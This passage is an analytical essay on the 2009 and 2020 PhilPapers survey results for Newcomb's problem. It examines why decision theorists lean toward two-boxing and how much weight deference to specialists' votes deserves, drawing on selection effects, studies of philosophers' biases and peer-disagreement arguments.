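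There were 727 respondents, and the published results concentrate on the 216 who were from the invited faculty. They greatly underestimated the number of "other" answers, despite the starting position of the form. Bourget and Chalmers thought this mistake might be more about how people answer surveys than about philosophy, so they removed the "other" category from both the guesses and the results and rescaled the remaining percentages to add up to 100.

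On this measure, the average guess for two-boxing was 60.0%. The true figure was 59.6%. As a group, then, philosophers were almost exactly right.

Individual guesses about Newcomb's problem were off by an average of 15.7 percentage points, slightly worse than the average of 14.8 points across all the questions. The average guess can still be accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one philosopher guesses that two-boxers have 45% and another guesses 75%, their average of 60% is about right, but each of them is about 15 points off, and the first wrongly expects one-boxers to be in the majority. Bourget and Chalmers do not publish the individual guesses. If the guesses followed a bell curve, an average error of this size would mean that around three in ten respondents expected a one-boxing majority.

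Averaging many guesses instead of relying on a single one would have worked for Newcomb's problem, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Only five of the 30 questions had average estimates within 1.2 points of the result. The group got the leading view wrong on four questions. For instance, it expected 68% of those with a view to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46% did. It also expected an even split over the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by meaning alone from statements that depend on how the world is. The distinction was accepted by 71%. People tended to err in the same direction in these cases, so collecting more guesses would not have helped.

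Familiarity with the profession is only a limited help in predicting philosophers' views. Philosophers outside the invited group did a little worse than those inside it, with an average error of 16.7 points. A member of the survey team wrote on the forum that, even after seeing results from the test versions, they had privately predicted a large majority for Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are only regularities in what happens. In the survey, non-Humeans outnumbered Humeans by more than two to one.

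Bourget and Chalmers found that respondents, on average, underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4, the opposite of what we would expect if people imagined that others agreed with them. These effects are small, but they mean that a two-boxer who hears a one-boxer call one-boxing unpopular cannot simply correct for wishful thinking.

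Bourget and Chalmers argue that such errors matter in practice because a field's received wisdom depends less on what most people believe than on what most people *believe* most people believe. A philosopher who thinks that nearly all her colleagues take both boxes may feel that she has to defend one-boxing at length before using it as a premise, or may leave it out altogether. If she leaves it out, others have a further reason to think that hardly anyone holds the view. Someone who estimates expert opinion by reading papers and talking to colleagues can pick up this distortion and has no easy way of noticing it.

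Anyone who sets credences by guessing what experts think, without a survey, therefore takes on an error of about 15 points, on top of any error the experts themselves make. On a two-way question, that is the difference between an even split and 65 to 35. The error may well be larger for specialists' opinions, since the Metasurvey covered only guesses about the faculty as a whole. So the group's near-perfect estimate of 60% gives no reason to trust the profession's impression of decision theorists.

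## The 2020 PhilPapers survey

Only 27 specialists in decision theory picked a side in 2009, too few to show whether they differ from other philosophers. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers ran the survey again with a much larger group. Two-boxing again had a modest lead among philosophers in general. Its lead among specialists was very wide, and this time the difference between the two groups was too large to explain by chance.

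### A wider population

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers had faculty lists for only a limited set of departments. By 2020 they could draw on PhilPeople, a database of philosophers around the world. They invited all regular faculty in philosophy departments that grant bachelor's degrees and have at least four members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In other countries they invited only philosophers who had published in English, in departments with at least four such people. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

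The response rate was 23%, about half the 2009 rate. The survey was longer, with at least 50 questions instead of 30, and 487 more people agreed to take part but never finished. The 2020 results cover much more of the profession than the 2009 results, but they depend more on who was willing to answer.

Newcomb's problem was one of 40 main questions put to all respondents. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives it the same bare wording as in 2009. Several of the new questions included a few words of explanation. The one about the experience machine, a device that would give you any experiences you liked, asked "would you enter?", and another asked what one "ought" to do. Bourget and Chalmers kept the old questions unchanged so that they could compare the two surveys, so the Newcomb question remained ambiguous between what one would do and what is rational.

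The 2020 survey changed the answer form. In 2009, someone who liked both answers could only tick "accept both". In 2020, respondents could accept, reject or lean toward or against each answer separately, or write in an alternative. Bourget and Chalmers therefore give two kinds of percentage. The inclusive figure for an answer counts everyone who endorsed it, including those who also endorsed another, and the exclusive figure counts only people who endorsed nothing else. On some questions the two figures differ widely. For example, 55.8% endorsed understanding as the most important aim of philosophy, but only 29.6% endorsed understanding alone. On Newcomb's problem the new form made almost no difference, because only about half a dozen people endorsed both answers.

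### The result

| Answer | Respondents | Share of the 1,071 who answered | Share of all 1,785 | Share of all, corrected for response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 418 | 39.0% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| One box | 334 | 31.2% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| "Other" answers | 323 | 30.2% | 18.1% | not given |

The counts add up to slightly more than 1,071 because a few people endorsed both answers. Among respondents who took a side, about 56% chose two boxes. If philosophers with a view were evenly split, a lead of 84 votes would come up by chance less than one time in a hundred.

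Another 714 people, 40% of all respondents, skipped the question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, this was the highest number for any main question. The question about the nature of time was second, with 662, while the question about God had only 15.

For the last column of the table, Bourget and Chalmers gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to the others. To identify these groups, they compared the people who replied with the whole invited group, using publication records to estimate each person's field and first names to estimate gender. Philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented, at 1.54 times their share of the invited group. The ratio was 0.73 for historians of philosophy, 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women.

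The correction lowered the figures for both answers, presumably because the groups that replied less often also know the problem less well. But the split between the two sides barely changed, with 55% of those who chose a side favoring two-boxing. The correction adjusts only for field and gender, and Bourget and Chalmers think other biases probably remain.

The lead depended heavily on where respondents worked. For comparisons with 2009, Bourget and Chalmers picked out 100 comparable departments, chosen by much the same rankings as before. Of the 2,407 philosophers in them, 648 completed the survey. Subtracting their answers from the totals gives the answers from everyone else, assuming that all 648 are among the 1,785:

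| Exclusive answers | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxing among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments (648 respondents) | 202 | 130 | 61% |
| All other departments (about 1,137) | 210 | 199 | 51% |

So nearly all of two-boxing's lead came from the comparable departments, which are highly ranked and largely analytic. Philosophers elsewhere were almost evenly split, and about 47% of them skipped the question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it, against 27% in the comparable departments.

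### The specialists

Forty-eight respondents named decision theory as an area of specialisation, and every one of them answered the question. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that collects figures from the survey's website, reports that 73% of them chose two boxes and 21% chose one. That is 35 people and 10 people. (The post gives the gap as 58 points, but it is 52.)

With 48 people, the uncertainty is still considerable. The observed share is 35/48, or 0.729. Its standard error, which measures how much the share typically varies from sample to sample, is √(0.729 × 0.271 / 48) = 0.064. The usual approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 60% to 85%. This method is a little unreliable for small, lopsided samples. A better method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, includes every true share that would make a result like 35 out of 48 reasonably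 likely, and it gives 59% to 83%.

Even the bottom of that range is a clear majority. For the 31 specialists in the 2009 survey, the same method gives about 44% to 76%, so two-boxers could have been a minority of specialists then. Both intervals account only for random sampling error. If two-boxing specialists were more likely to reply than one-boxing ones, the true share could lie outside them.

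The comparison with other philosophers is also much clearer than in 2009. Bourget and Chalmers found that, among respondents who took a side, 22.7% of specialists chose one box, against 46.1% of everyone else. The gap was 23 points, up from 11 in 2009. If specialists had divided like their colleagues, about 20 of the 44 with a view would have chosen one box. Only 10 did, and chance would very rarely produce a shortfall that large. Only a few of the survey's other differences between specialists and non-specialists were larger. The largest by far were in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists with a view were theists, against 17% of others.

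The 31 specialists from 2009 and the 48 from 2020 can't be pooled as 79 independent respondents. Twenty-two of the 48 worked in departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, and some of them may well have answered both times. The other 26 mostly worked in departments that Bourget and Chalmers had not invited before, and they too favoured two boxes, by roughly 19 to 5. Philosophers outside the top group of departments were almost evenly split overall, so the specialists' preference does not simply reflect that of their colleagues.

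Bourget and Chalmers list the most significant correlations between philosophical views and respondents' region, nationality, country of PhD, year of birth, gender and field. The only one listed for Newcomb's problem is a correlation of −0.13 between specialising in decision theory and one-boxing, meaning that specialists were less likely to one-box. The correlation is small partly because specialists are such a small part of the sample. No correlation with year of birth is listed for Newcomb's problem, so there is no sign that younger philosophers are moving towards either answer, although the list could have left out a weak trend.

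### Other fields

The author of *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* thinks decision theorists are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem and wanted to know whether other fields had done better. The post lists every field with enough answers, using mainly the comparable departments and leaving out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. These are some of its rows, in order of two-boxing's lead:

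| Field | Respondents | Two boxes | One box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 73% | 23% |
| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 54% | 23% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 48% | 19% |
| General philosophy of science | 53 | 51% | 26% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 47% | 25% |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 45% | 25% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 47% | 32% |
| *All fields* | *470* | *43%* | *28%* |
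| Metaphysics | 123 | 44% | 32% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 42% | 32% |
| Applied ethics | 50 | 38% | 34% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 36% | 32% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 21% | 29% |
| Ancient Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 29% | 41% |

Only specialists in aesthetics and ancient philosophy leaned towards one box, and the percentages make this lean look stronger than it is because both groups were small. Among the 17 specialists in ancient philosophy, 7 chose one box and 5 chose two. Among the 14 in aesthetics, 4 chose one box and 3 chose two. If one person in each field had switched from one box to two, neither field would have leaned towards one box.

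Much the same is true of the order of the whole list. Two-boxing led by 15 points across the comparable departments. In a random group of 50 people from those departments, the lead would typically differ from that by about 12 points, so the 4-point leads in applied ethics and the philosophy of cognitive science are unremarkable. By the same calculation, every field in the post is within one and a half standard errors of the average except decision theory, which is about two away even with only 22 people. The fields also overlap, since respondents could name several.

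The post's author suggests an explanation for the ranking, with low confidence. Historians of philosophy, aestheticians, philosophers of religion and applied ethicists may have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy, so their answers may be closer to those of the general public, who mostly take one box. This would also help explain why the leading departments favour two boxes more than other departments do. If so, philosophers of gender, race and sexuality should also lean towards one box, but they favoured two by 7 to 3. The author admits to being confused, and notes that when few people in a field know the problem, a single email thread could change enough of their answers to alter the result.

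A commenter on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* sorted respondents by their other answers instead of their fields, and found 17 groups with at least as many one-boxers as two-boxers. Virtue ethicists favoured one box by 112 to 100, communitarians in political philosophy by 84 to 67, and people who prefer a pragmatic reply to scepticism about the external world by 51 to 37. Several of these groups are somewhat removed from the analytic mainstream, but philosophers who identify with W. V. Quine, one of the most central figures in analytic philosophy, also favoured one box, by 33 to 22. With a hundred questions to sort by, some groups would favour one box by chance.

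### Change since 2009

The headline results from 2009 and 2020 are misleading when compared directly. In 2009, 31.4% chose two boxes and 21.3% chose one, and in 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. Most of the apparent gain of eight to ten points for each answer comes from the denominator, because the main 2009 figures include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, and the main 2020 figures leave them out. Including them in 2020 lowers two-boxing to 23.4%, an apparent loss of eight points since 2009. This comparison is also misleading, because the 2020 survey reached many departments where fewer people know the problem. The 2020 survey also introduced the option of endorsing several answers, but this has a trivial effect on the comparison for this question.

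To compare like with like, Bourget and Chalmers used only the comparable departments, counted only exclusive answers, and put the people who skipped the question or did not know the problem back under "other". They also followed the people from the 2009 target group who answered both surveys:

| | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
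|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| "Other" answers | 47.3% | 48.7% | 41.9% | 44.8% |

Bourget and Chalmers measure change by the swing towards an answer, which is its relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. An answer's relative strength is its percentage minus the average percentage of all the answers on offer. In the comparable departments, the two answers to Newcomb's problem averaged 26.35% in 2009 and 25.65% in 2020. Two-boxing was 5.05 points above average in 2009 and 5.55 points above in 2020, a swing of half a point towards two-boxing. The largest swing on any question was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context.

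People who answered both surveys showed no swing. Their percentages fit a group of 337, in which the number of two-boxers fell from 118 to 113 and the number of one-boxers from 78 to 73. Bourget and Chalmers found that most swings in this group were under two points, which they take as some support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because swings are net figures. If twenty people had switched from one box to two and twenty others had switched the other way, the totals would be the same as if nobody had switched. The percentages also don't measure changes in confidence, such as going from accepting an answer to leaning toward it. The table does show that no argument published between the surveys persuaded many more people to switch to one side than to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in those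 years and Ahmed's collection of essays appeared, but neither had a visible effect on the totals.

If people move towards two-boxing as they learn more, as suggested earlier, they seem to stop by the time they have a post in a leading department. The table shows that eleven more years in the profession made no difference to the balance between one-boxing and two-boxing.

The nearly identical results from the comparable departments in 2009 and 2020 are a little weaker as evidence of stable opinion than they appear. Only 27% of the philosophers in these departments completed the 2020 survey, well below the 2009 rate, and Bourget and Chalmers warn that some apparent changes may come from changes in who replied. A change in who replied could also hide a real change in opinion.

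The shift was larger among specialists in the comparable departments, of whom 61.3% (19 of 31) chose two boxes in 2009 and 73% (16 of 22) in 2020. But chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups this small, so it may not reflect any real difference in opinion. The forum post's author concludes from these figures that academic decision theory has got worse, while acknowledging that the numbers are small.

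### Limits of multiple-choice surveys

Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge "a strong analytic and English-language bias" in both the people they surveyed and the questions they chose. Four-fifths of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. The bias in the questions is partly due to the survey's format. Bourget and Chalmers wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half of the invited philosophers would know, and they found none from non-Western or non-analytic traditions. They say that in retrospect they could have done more to reflect the diversity of philosophy today.

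Fixed options can also separate people who agree. When asked whether classical or non-classical logic is correct, 76 respondents endorsed both, while 35 others wrote in "pluralism", which is much the same position, so counting only one group underestimates the view's popularity. The same could happen with Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who thinks that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that it would be better to be disposed to take one, could reasonably answer "two boxes". She could also answer "one box" if she takes the question to be about the better disposition, endorse both, or call the question too unclear. We can't tell from the totals how many respondents hold this view or which answers they gave.

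Another worry is that people's answers may depend on what they have just been asked. This happened with the trolley case and the footbridge case, which asks whether to save five people by pushing a man off a bridge. Among respondents who took a side on the trolley case, 89% would divert the trolley when the two questions came in one order and 78% when they came in the other.

Bourget and Chalmers also checked every ordered pair of the 100 questions for order effects, 9,900 comparisons in all. Apart from the trolley and footbridge pair, only one effect was strong enough to distinguish from noise, and it did not involve Newcomb's problem. A weaker effect could have gone unnoticed among so many comparisons, but question order is unlikely to explain the two-boxing lead.

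Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), repeated the 2009 survey and extended it to look for links between professional philosophers' views and their psychological traits. Bourget and Chalmers mention this replication only in a footnote and do not compare its results on Newcomb's problem with their own. A link between temperament and the number of boxes people take would matter to anyone who uses the surveys as evidence, because a preference that comes from temperament is weak evidence of which answer is correct.

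## What the specialists' lean is evidence of: the debate since 2009

Among philosophers who took a side in 2020, about 77% of decision theorists chose two boxes, against 54% of everyone else. Perhaps decision theorists understand the arguments better, and the arguments favour two-boxing. Or perhaps people who already like the reasoning behind two-boxing are more likely to take up the subject. Students may also absorb the view from their teachers and from a literature in which two-boxing is the orthodox answer. All three explanations could be partly true, but an outsider has reason to move towards two-boxing only to the extent that the gap comes from better understanding.

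Bourget and Chalmers are cautious about giving specialists' views extra weight. They see a possible case for it where specialising changes people's views, rather than their views leading them to specialise. But they say they cannot tell from their data which influences which, or whether specialist opinion has any connection with the truth. They are not even sure that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

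Selection or training could each produce the gap without being very strong. Suppose future decision theorists come from a pool that divides 54 to 46, as other philosophers do. Selection alone could produce the gap if two-boxers were about three times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field. Training alone could produce it if about half of the one-boxers who entered switched to two-boxing and no two-boxers switched.

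Decision theorists differ from other philosophers on questions besides Newcomb's problem. In 2020 they were more likely to count formal methods among the most useful in philosophy (a correlation of 0.14) and to hold a Humean view of practical reason (0.21), on which, roughly, what you have reason to do depends on what you want. Both correlations are weak, but a taste for formal methods probably often comes before a career in a mathematical subject, so some selection seems likely. It is less clear that such selection would favour two-boxing, since EDT and CDT are equally formal and equally about getting people what they want.

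### Shulman's puzzle

Carl Shulman wrote the LessWrong post about why theists, undergraduates and LessWrong members favour one-boxing. He is a one-boxer, but he thought the lean towards two-boxing among philosophers, and especially among specialists, gave him a reason to re-examine his view. He also wanted to know why LessWrong members leaned so heavily towards one-boxing. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 726 members chose one box and 78 chose two, or about 9 to 1.

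LessWrong members may have been hedging, since much more money is at stake if a theory that favours one-boxing is correct. Shulman polled them on their confidence, and a majority said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, which counts somewhat against hedging. But he called the test weak, and someone who hedges could still be very confident that hedging is right.

Shulman also considered what each group had read. He guessed that new graduate students would move towards one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code, but he doubted that this would turn a majority of almost 3 to 1 for two-boxing into one of 9 to 1 for one-boxing. Nearly all the LessWrong posts about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Philosophical training is associated with two-boxing, so he thought LessWrong members might lean towards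 one-boxing partly because they had less of that training.

Several people replied by looking for the same influences among LessWrong's members. One commenter's possible explanations for the members' one-boxing included that they had read Yudkowsky's arguments, that the forum attracted people who already agreed with him, that they were copying a charismatic leader, and that one-boxing is correct. The same explanations, with different names, are offered for decision theorists' views. A one-boxer who discounts the specialists' votes because of selection and imitation should therefore discount LessWrong's at least as much.

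Another commenter suggested that people with a lot of training in logic overthink the problem and get confused. Someone else replied that confusion would not explain why the trend is so firmly in one direction. This is a good reply to any explanation that treats specialists as merely unreliable, because random mistakes pull a group towards an even split. To explain a lean of 35 to 10 as a mistake, we need something that pushes most specialists the same way.

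One commenter who replied to Shulman did propose a mistake of that kind. The commenter said that philosophers had a convincing technical theory that recommended two boxes, while the theory needed to defend one-boxing was even more technical and nobody had worked it out. On this account, the specialists understood the available arguments, but those arguments were incomplete. The commenter thought a good enough presentation of the missing theory might convert much of the field.

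FDT appeared in 2017, and three years later the specialists still favoured two boxes. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because three years is a short time in philosophy and the survey did not record who had read about FDT.

The two groups may also have been answering different questions. One commenter thought that philosophers were asking which *decision* does best and LessWrong members which *theory* does best, and said that nearly all defenders of CDT would agree that it can be rational to adopt a different theory if you get to choose in advance. If so, part of the disagreement is verbal. But a defender of timeless decision theory replied that he considered one-boxing the rational decision, and not just the output of a useful theory, so he and the two-boxers do disagree.

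### Bensinger's tests

Rob Bensinger, who collected the 2020 figures in a forum post, called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem. He looked for other signs of poor judgement among them, using questions he thought had fairly clear answers, but mostly found the opposite. By his standards, they did very well on the nature of time, personal identity and whether a person could survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy. He ended up more hopeful of reaching agreement with them.

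This result is awkward for anyone who thinks the field attracts bad reasoners. Bensinger's tests depend on his own opinions, but that makes the result more awkward for him, since the people he thinks are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem are, by his own standards, unusually sensible on other questions. Sensible people could still have learned one bad argument from each other.

A two-boxer asked in the comments why Bensinger had concluded that the experts were wrong instead of considering that they might be right. Bensinger answered that he already knew the arguments that had persuaded them, and that counting both the arguments and the fact that they had persuaded people would count the same evidence twice. He added that he would not move towards theism either, even if philosophers of religion agreed with him about physics.

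I would rely on Bensinger's reply only to the extent that he has judged the arguments correctly, and the specialists' disagreement is a reason to doubt that he has.

If he has misjudged one of them, he probably can't tell by looking at it again, and the verdicts of other careful people are one of the few ways he could find out.

Bensinger had suggested that some fields favour one-boxing more than others either because they had seen less of analytic philosophy or because they were sensible enough to see through its bad arguments. Another commenter pointed out that these two ideas together could explain almost any ranking of the fields, and Bensinger agreed that the explanation therefore deserved less credit for fitting the results.

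The selection and training explanations have the same weakness unless someone says beforehand what each predicts. The most useful data would come from following students for years, starting before their first decision theory class and including those who leave philosophy. If selection explains the lean, the students who go on to specialise will already favour two boxes before that class, and few will change their minds. If training explains it, students will move towards whatever view their own teachers hold. If understanding explains it, they will move towards two boxes even when a one-boxer teaches them, and the students who can best state both sides will move the most.

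De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, recalls a well-known example of the pattern we would expect if training shaped philosophers' views. G. A. Cohen remarked that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most Harvard students rejected it. Both groups presumably knew the main arguments. We would learn much more about Newcomb's problem by comparing the students of one-boxing and two-boxing supervisors in the same way than by counting votes again.

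### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Theism, which showed one of the two largest gaps between specialists and other philosophers in the 2020 survey, is a useful test of deference. Among those who took a side, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Anyone who moves towards two-boxing because the specialists favour it needs to explain why she doesn't also move towards belief in God.

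Soon after the first survey, the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that philosophers of religion and specialists in medieval philosophy have studied the arguments for theism in the most depth. If they are far more likely to accept theism, then most other philosophers are too confident in atheism. A two-boxer would argue the same way from the views of decision theorists.

The usual answer is that religious people are more likely to become philosophers of religion. Skeptic Ink describes an argument for this from data De Cruz collected earlier, in which the ratio of theists to atheists and agnostics was even higher before people encountered the field than after.

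De Cruz's 2018 study allows a similar calculation. She surveyed philosophers of religion about why they chose the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 respondents whose replies she analysed, 85 were theists and 33 were atheists or agnostics. Eleven of the theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and twelve of the atheists and agnostics had once been believers. Before those changes, the group had about 86 believers and 32 non-believers, almost the same balance as when she surveyed them. About 44% of respondents gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for entering the field.

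So most of the lean towards theism was there from the start. It is less clear from the same figures how studying the arguments affects belief. About 14% of those who started as believers lost their belief, while about 34% of those who started as non-believers gained it. De Cruz stresses that former believers make up a much larger share of the atheists and agnostics (12 of 33) than former non-believers do of the theists (11 of 85). This doesn't show that study undermines faith, because far more people started as believers and so more of them could change.

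That second comparison could be cited in support of the blog's argument, but it is not strong evidence either. De Cruz asked about changes at any time, so some people may have converted first and taken up philosophy of religion as a result. Others may have lost their faith and their interest in the subject together, and would then be missing from the sample. A study of decision theorists would need to avoid both problems.

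Selection can also affect the people outside a specialism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a newsletter article, argues that the profession's intellectual culture favours some kinds of students and assumptions, so the atheist majority among other philosophers may reflect that culture as much as the arguments. Likewise, the 54 to 46 split among other philosophers on Newcomb's problem is not a neutral baseline, because many of them learned about the problem in departments where two-boxing was already the more popular answer.

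The theism case shows that specialists can differ enormously from other philosophers even when most of the specialists held their view before they specialised. The size of the gap on Newcomb's problem is therefore not evidence of insight. But the two cases differ in an important way. In another LessWrong exchange, one member compared asking decision theorists about Newcomb's problem to asking priests about God, and another replied that people are unlikely to have convictions about decision theory before they study it.

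This seems right, and it makes strong selection less likely. But much weaker selection would be enough to explain the lean among decision theorists. For selection alone to explain the gaps in the two fields, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as other philosophers to enter philosophy of religion, but two-boxers only about three times as likely to enter decision theory. A mild preference for dominance arguments among people who enjoy formal puzzles might be enough to produce that difference.

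### How good are philosophers' judgements?

If understanding explains the specialists' lean, their expertise must make them better at judging cases like this one. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich say that a defender of philosophers' intuitions has to show both that they differ from ordinary people's and that they are less influenced by things that have no bearing on the truth. The survey results show a difference on Newcomb's problem, but they don't show that the specialists' intuitions are less influenced by such things.

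Most of the research on the second requirement concerns ethics, and its results are discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order in which people read moral cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the comparison groups. Their later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a good chance to do better, and compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

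All of them judged versions of the trolley problem. They also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other would have a one in four chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the safe option when the question mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, although the outcomes are the same. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing the case.

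The philosophers were as susceptible as the others to the order and wording of the cases, and the delay did not reduce these effects. Philosophers who knew the problems well, said their opinions were already stable, or claimed expertise on the specific issues were no less susceptible. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed the findings about order.

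There is also evidence that temperament affects expert opinion. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. This bias matters more for the specialists' lean than order effects do, because it could push a whole field in one direction if the field attracted people of a certain temperament.

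According to *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander argued in 2010 that philosophical expertise is unlike expertise in areas such as chess. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses the game and can learn from it, while a decision theorist rarely gets such a clear correction. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up with more money, but two-boxers deny that the money measures who chose rationally, so the two sides disagree about what would count as feedback.

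The best reply is that decision theorists rely on arguments rather than quick reactions to cases, and there is some evidence that philosophers are good at arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, and another by Livengood and colleagues that used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. *One Way To Do Philosophy* reports that people with philosophical training did up to three times as well on such tests as people without it.

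This helps the two-boxers' case, but perhaps not by much. The maths problems have known answers, so we can tell when reflection has corrected a mistake. With Newcomb's problem, we would first have to know that the ordinary preference for one box is a mistake. Cases can also influence arguments. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers went on to endorse. If decision theory is similar, a student who meets Nozick's paternity case before Newcomb's problem might settle on a different theory from one who meets them in the reverse order. Whole cohorts could then acquire the same lean from the order of topics in a standard course.

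### Deferring to experts and peers

Even imperfect experts may be more reliable than the person consulting them. Adam Elga, who wrote the play about the two professors, and David Christensen developed much of the philosophical case for taking their disagreement seriously. In a 2007 paper, Elga defended the "equal weight view". Suppose you thought beforehand that a friend was as likely as you to be right about some question. On this view, if you then find that you disagree, you should not be more confident that you are right than that she is. You can't judge her less reliable simply because she reached a different answer.

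Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out in their heads what each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become much less confident in their answers until they have checked. When someone is more reliable than you, it makes sense to move most of the way to her answer, as people do with a weather forecaster.

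On this view, Bensinger's worry about counting evidence twice does not settle the matter. A diner who has added up the bill knows all the figures her friend used, but if her friend gets a different answer, she still has reason to think she may have made a slip. De Cruz, citing a 2005 paper by Thomas Kelly, notes that a few philosophers hold the opposite view, that evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence is irrelevant to evaluating the evidence itself. That is hard to accept in the restaurant case, but it is more tempting in philosophy, where answers can't be checked with a calculator.

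Elga limited how far his view applies to messy real disputes. People who disagree about abortion, for instance, usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable. A one-boxer could say the same about two-boxers. But Bensinger could not say it very convincingly, because he found that decision theorists agreed with him on several related questions.

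The specialists' votes, then, should be some evidence for someone with no view of her own. But if ten diners all copy their total from the same phone, their agreement is about as much evidence as one diner's answer, and some decision theorists may have similarly taken their answer from a shared source.

### How much the votes are worth

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020, 35 specialists chose two boxes and 10 chose one. Suppose each is right with probability 0.6, whichever answer is correct. Each vote then multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the votes are independent, the 10 one-box votes cancel 10 of the two-box votes, leaving 25. Someone who started with even odds should end up at 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 to 1 in favour of two-boxing.

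That is far too much confidence to draw from a vote among people who are each only slightly better than a coin toss. The error comes from assuming that their votes are independent. Let *r* be the correlation between any two specialists' votes, given which answer is correct. It is 0 if they judge independently and 1 if they always vote alike. A group of *n* specialists is then worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Survey statisticians use a similar correction when they sample people in clusters, such as households.

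With all 48 specialists and *r* = 0.3, the formula gives 48/15.1, or about 3.2 independent opinions. If we keep the same proportions of votes, the net lead shrinks from 25 to about 1.7, and 1.5^1.7 is about 2.

| Correlation between votes | Equivalent number of independent opinions | Odds for two-boxing, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | about 25,000 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | about 6 to 1 |
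| 0.3 | 3.2 | about 2 to 1 |

So even a modest correlation removes nearly all of the apparent certainty. Surveying more decision theorists would restore little of it, because their answers can never count for more than 1/*r* independent opinions, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about three, however many specialists are surveyed.

The correction is rough because it treats every specialist as equally reliable and every pair as equally correlated, although two students of the same supervisor are presumably more alike than two strangers. The formula is also designed for averages rather than odds. The 0.6 probability that a specialist is right is a guess, and the result depends on it. If that probability were 0.7, the odds at a correlation of 0.3 would be about 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If it were 0.5, the specialists' votes would be no evidence either way,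 and if it were lower, they would count against two-boxing.

Nobody has measured the correlation either, but the size of the majority gives a hint. If 45 people judged independently and each had a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority as large as 35 to 10 for the correct answer would occur only about one time in a hundred. Either decision theorists are much more reliable than that, or they share influences that make them vote alike. Two-boxers will prefer the first explanation and one-boxers the second, and we can't tell from the survey which is right.

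We have to treat selection separately, because the formula covers only influences that make specialists' votes resemble each other. Suppose two-boxers are three times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field, and that studying it changes nobody's mind. Decision theorists would then favour two boxes by about the observed margin whichever answer was correct, and their lean would add nothing to what we could learn from the pool they came from.

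## From answers about boxes to credences in theories, 2016 to the present

The fact that 77% of the specialists who took a side in 2020 chose two boxes does not by itself justify a credence of 0.77 in CDT for someone with no view of her own. The share of people who choose an answer can differ a lot from their average confidence in it. If every two-boxer were 55% confident in their answer and every one-boxer 95% confident, the group's average credence in two-boxing would be only about 0.44. The 77% also leaves out anyone who picked no side. And both PhilPapers surveys asked respondents which act they favored, not which decision theory they accept.

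### What the voters might believe

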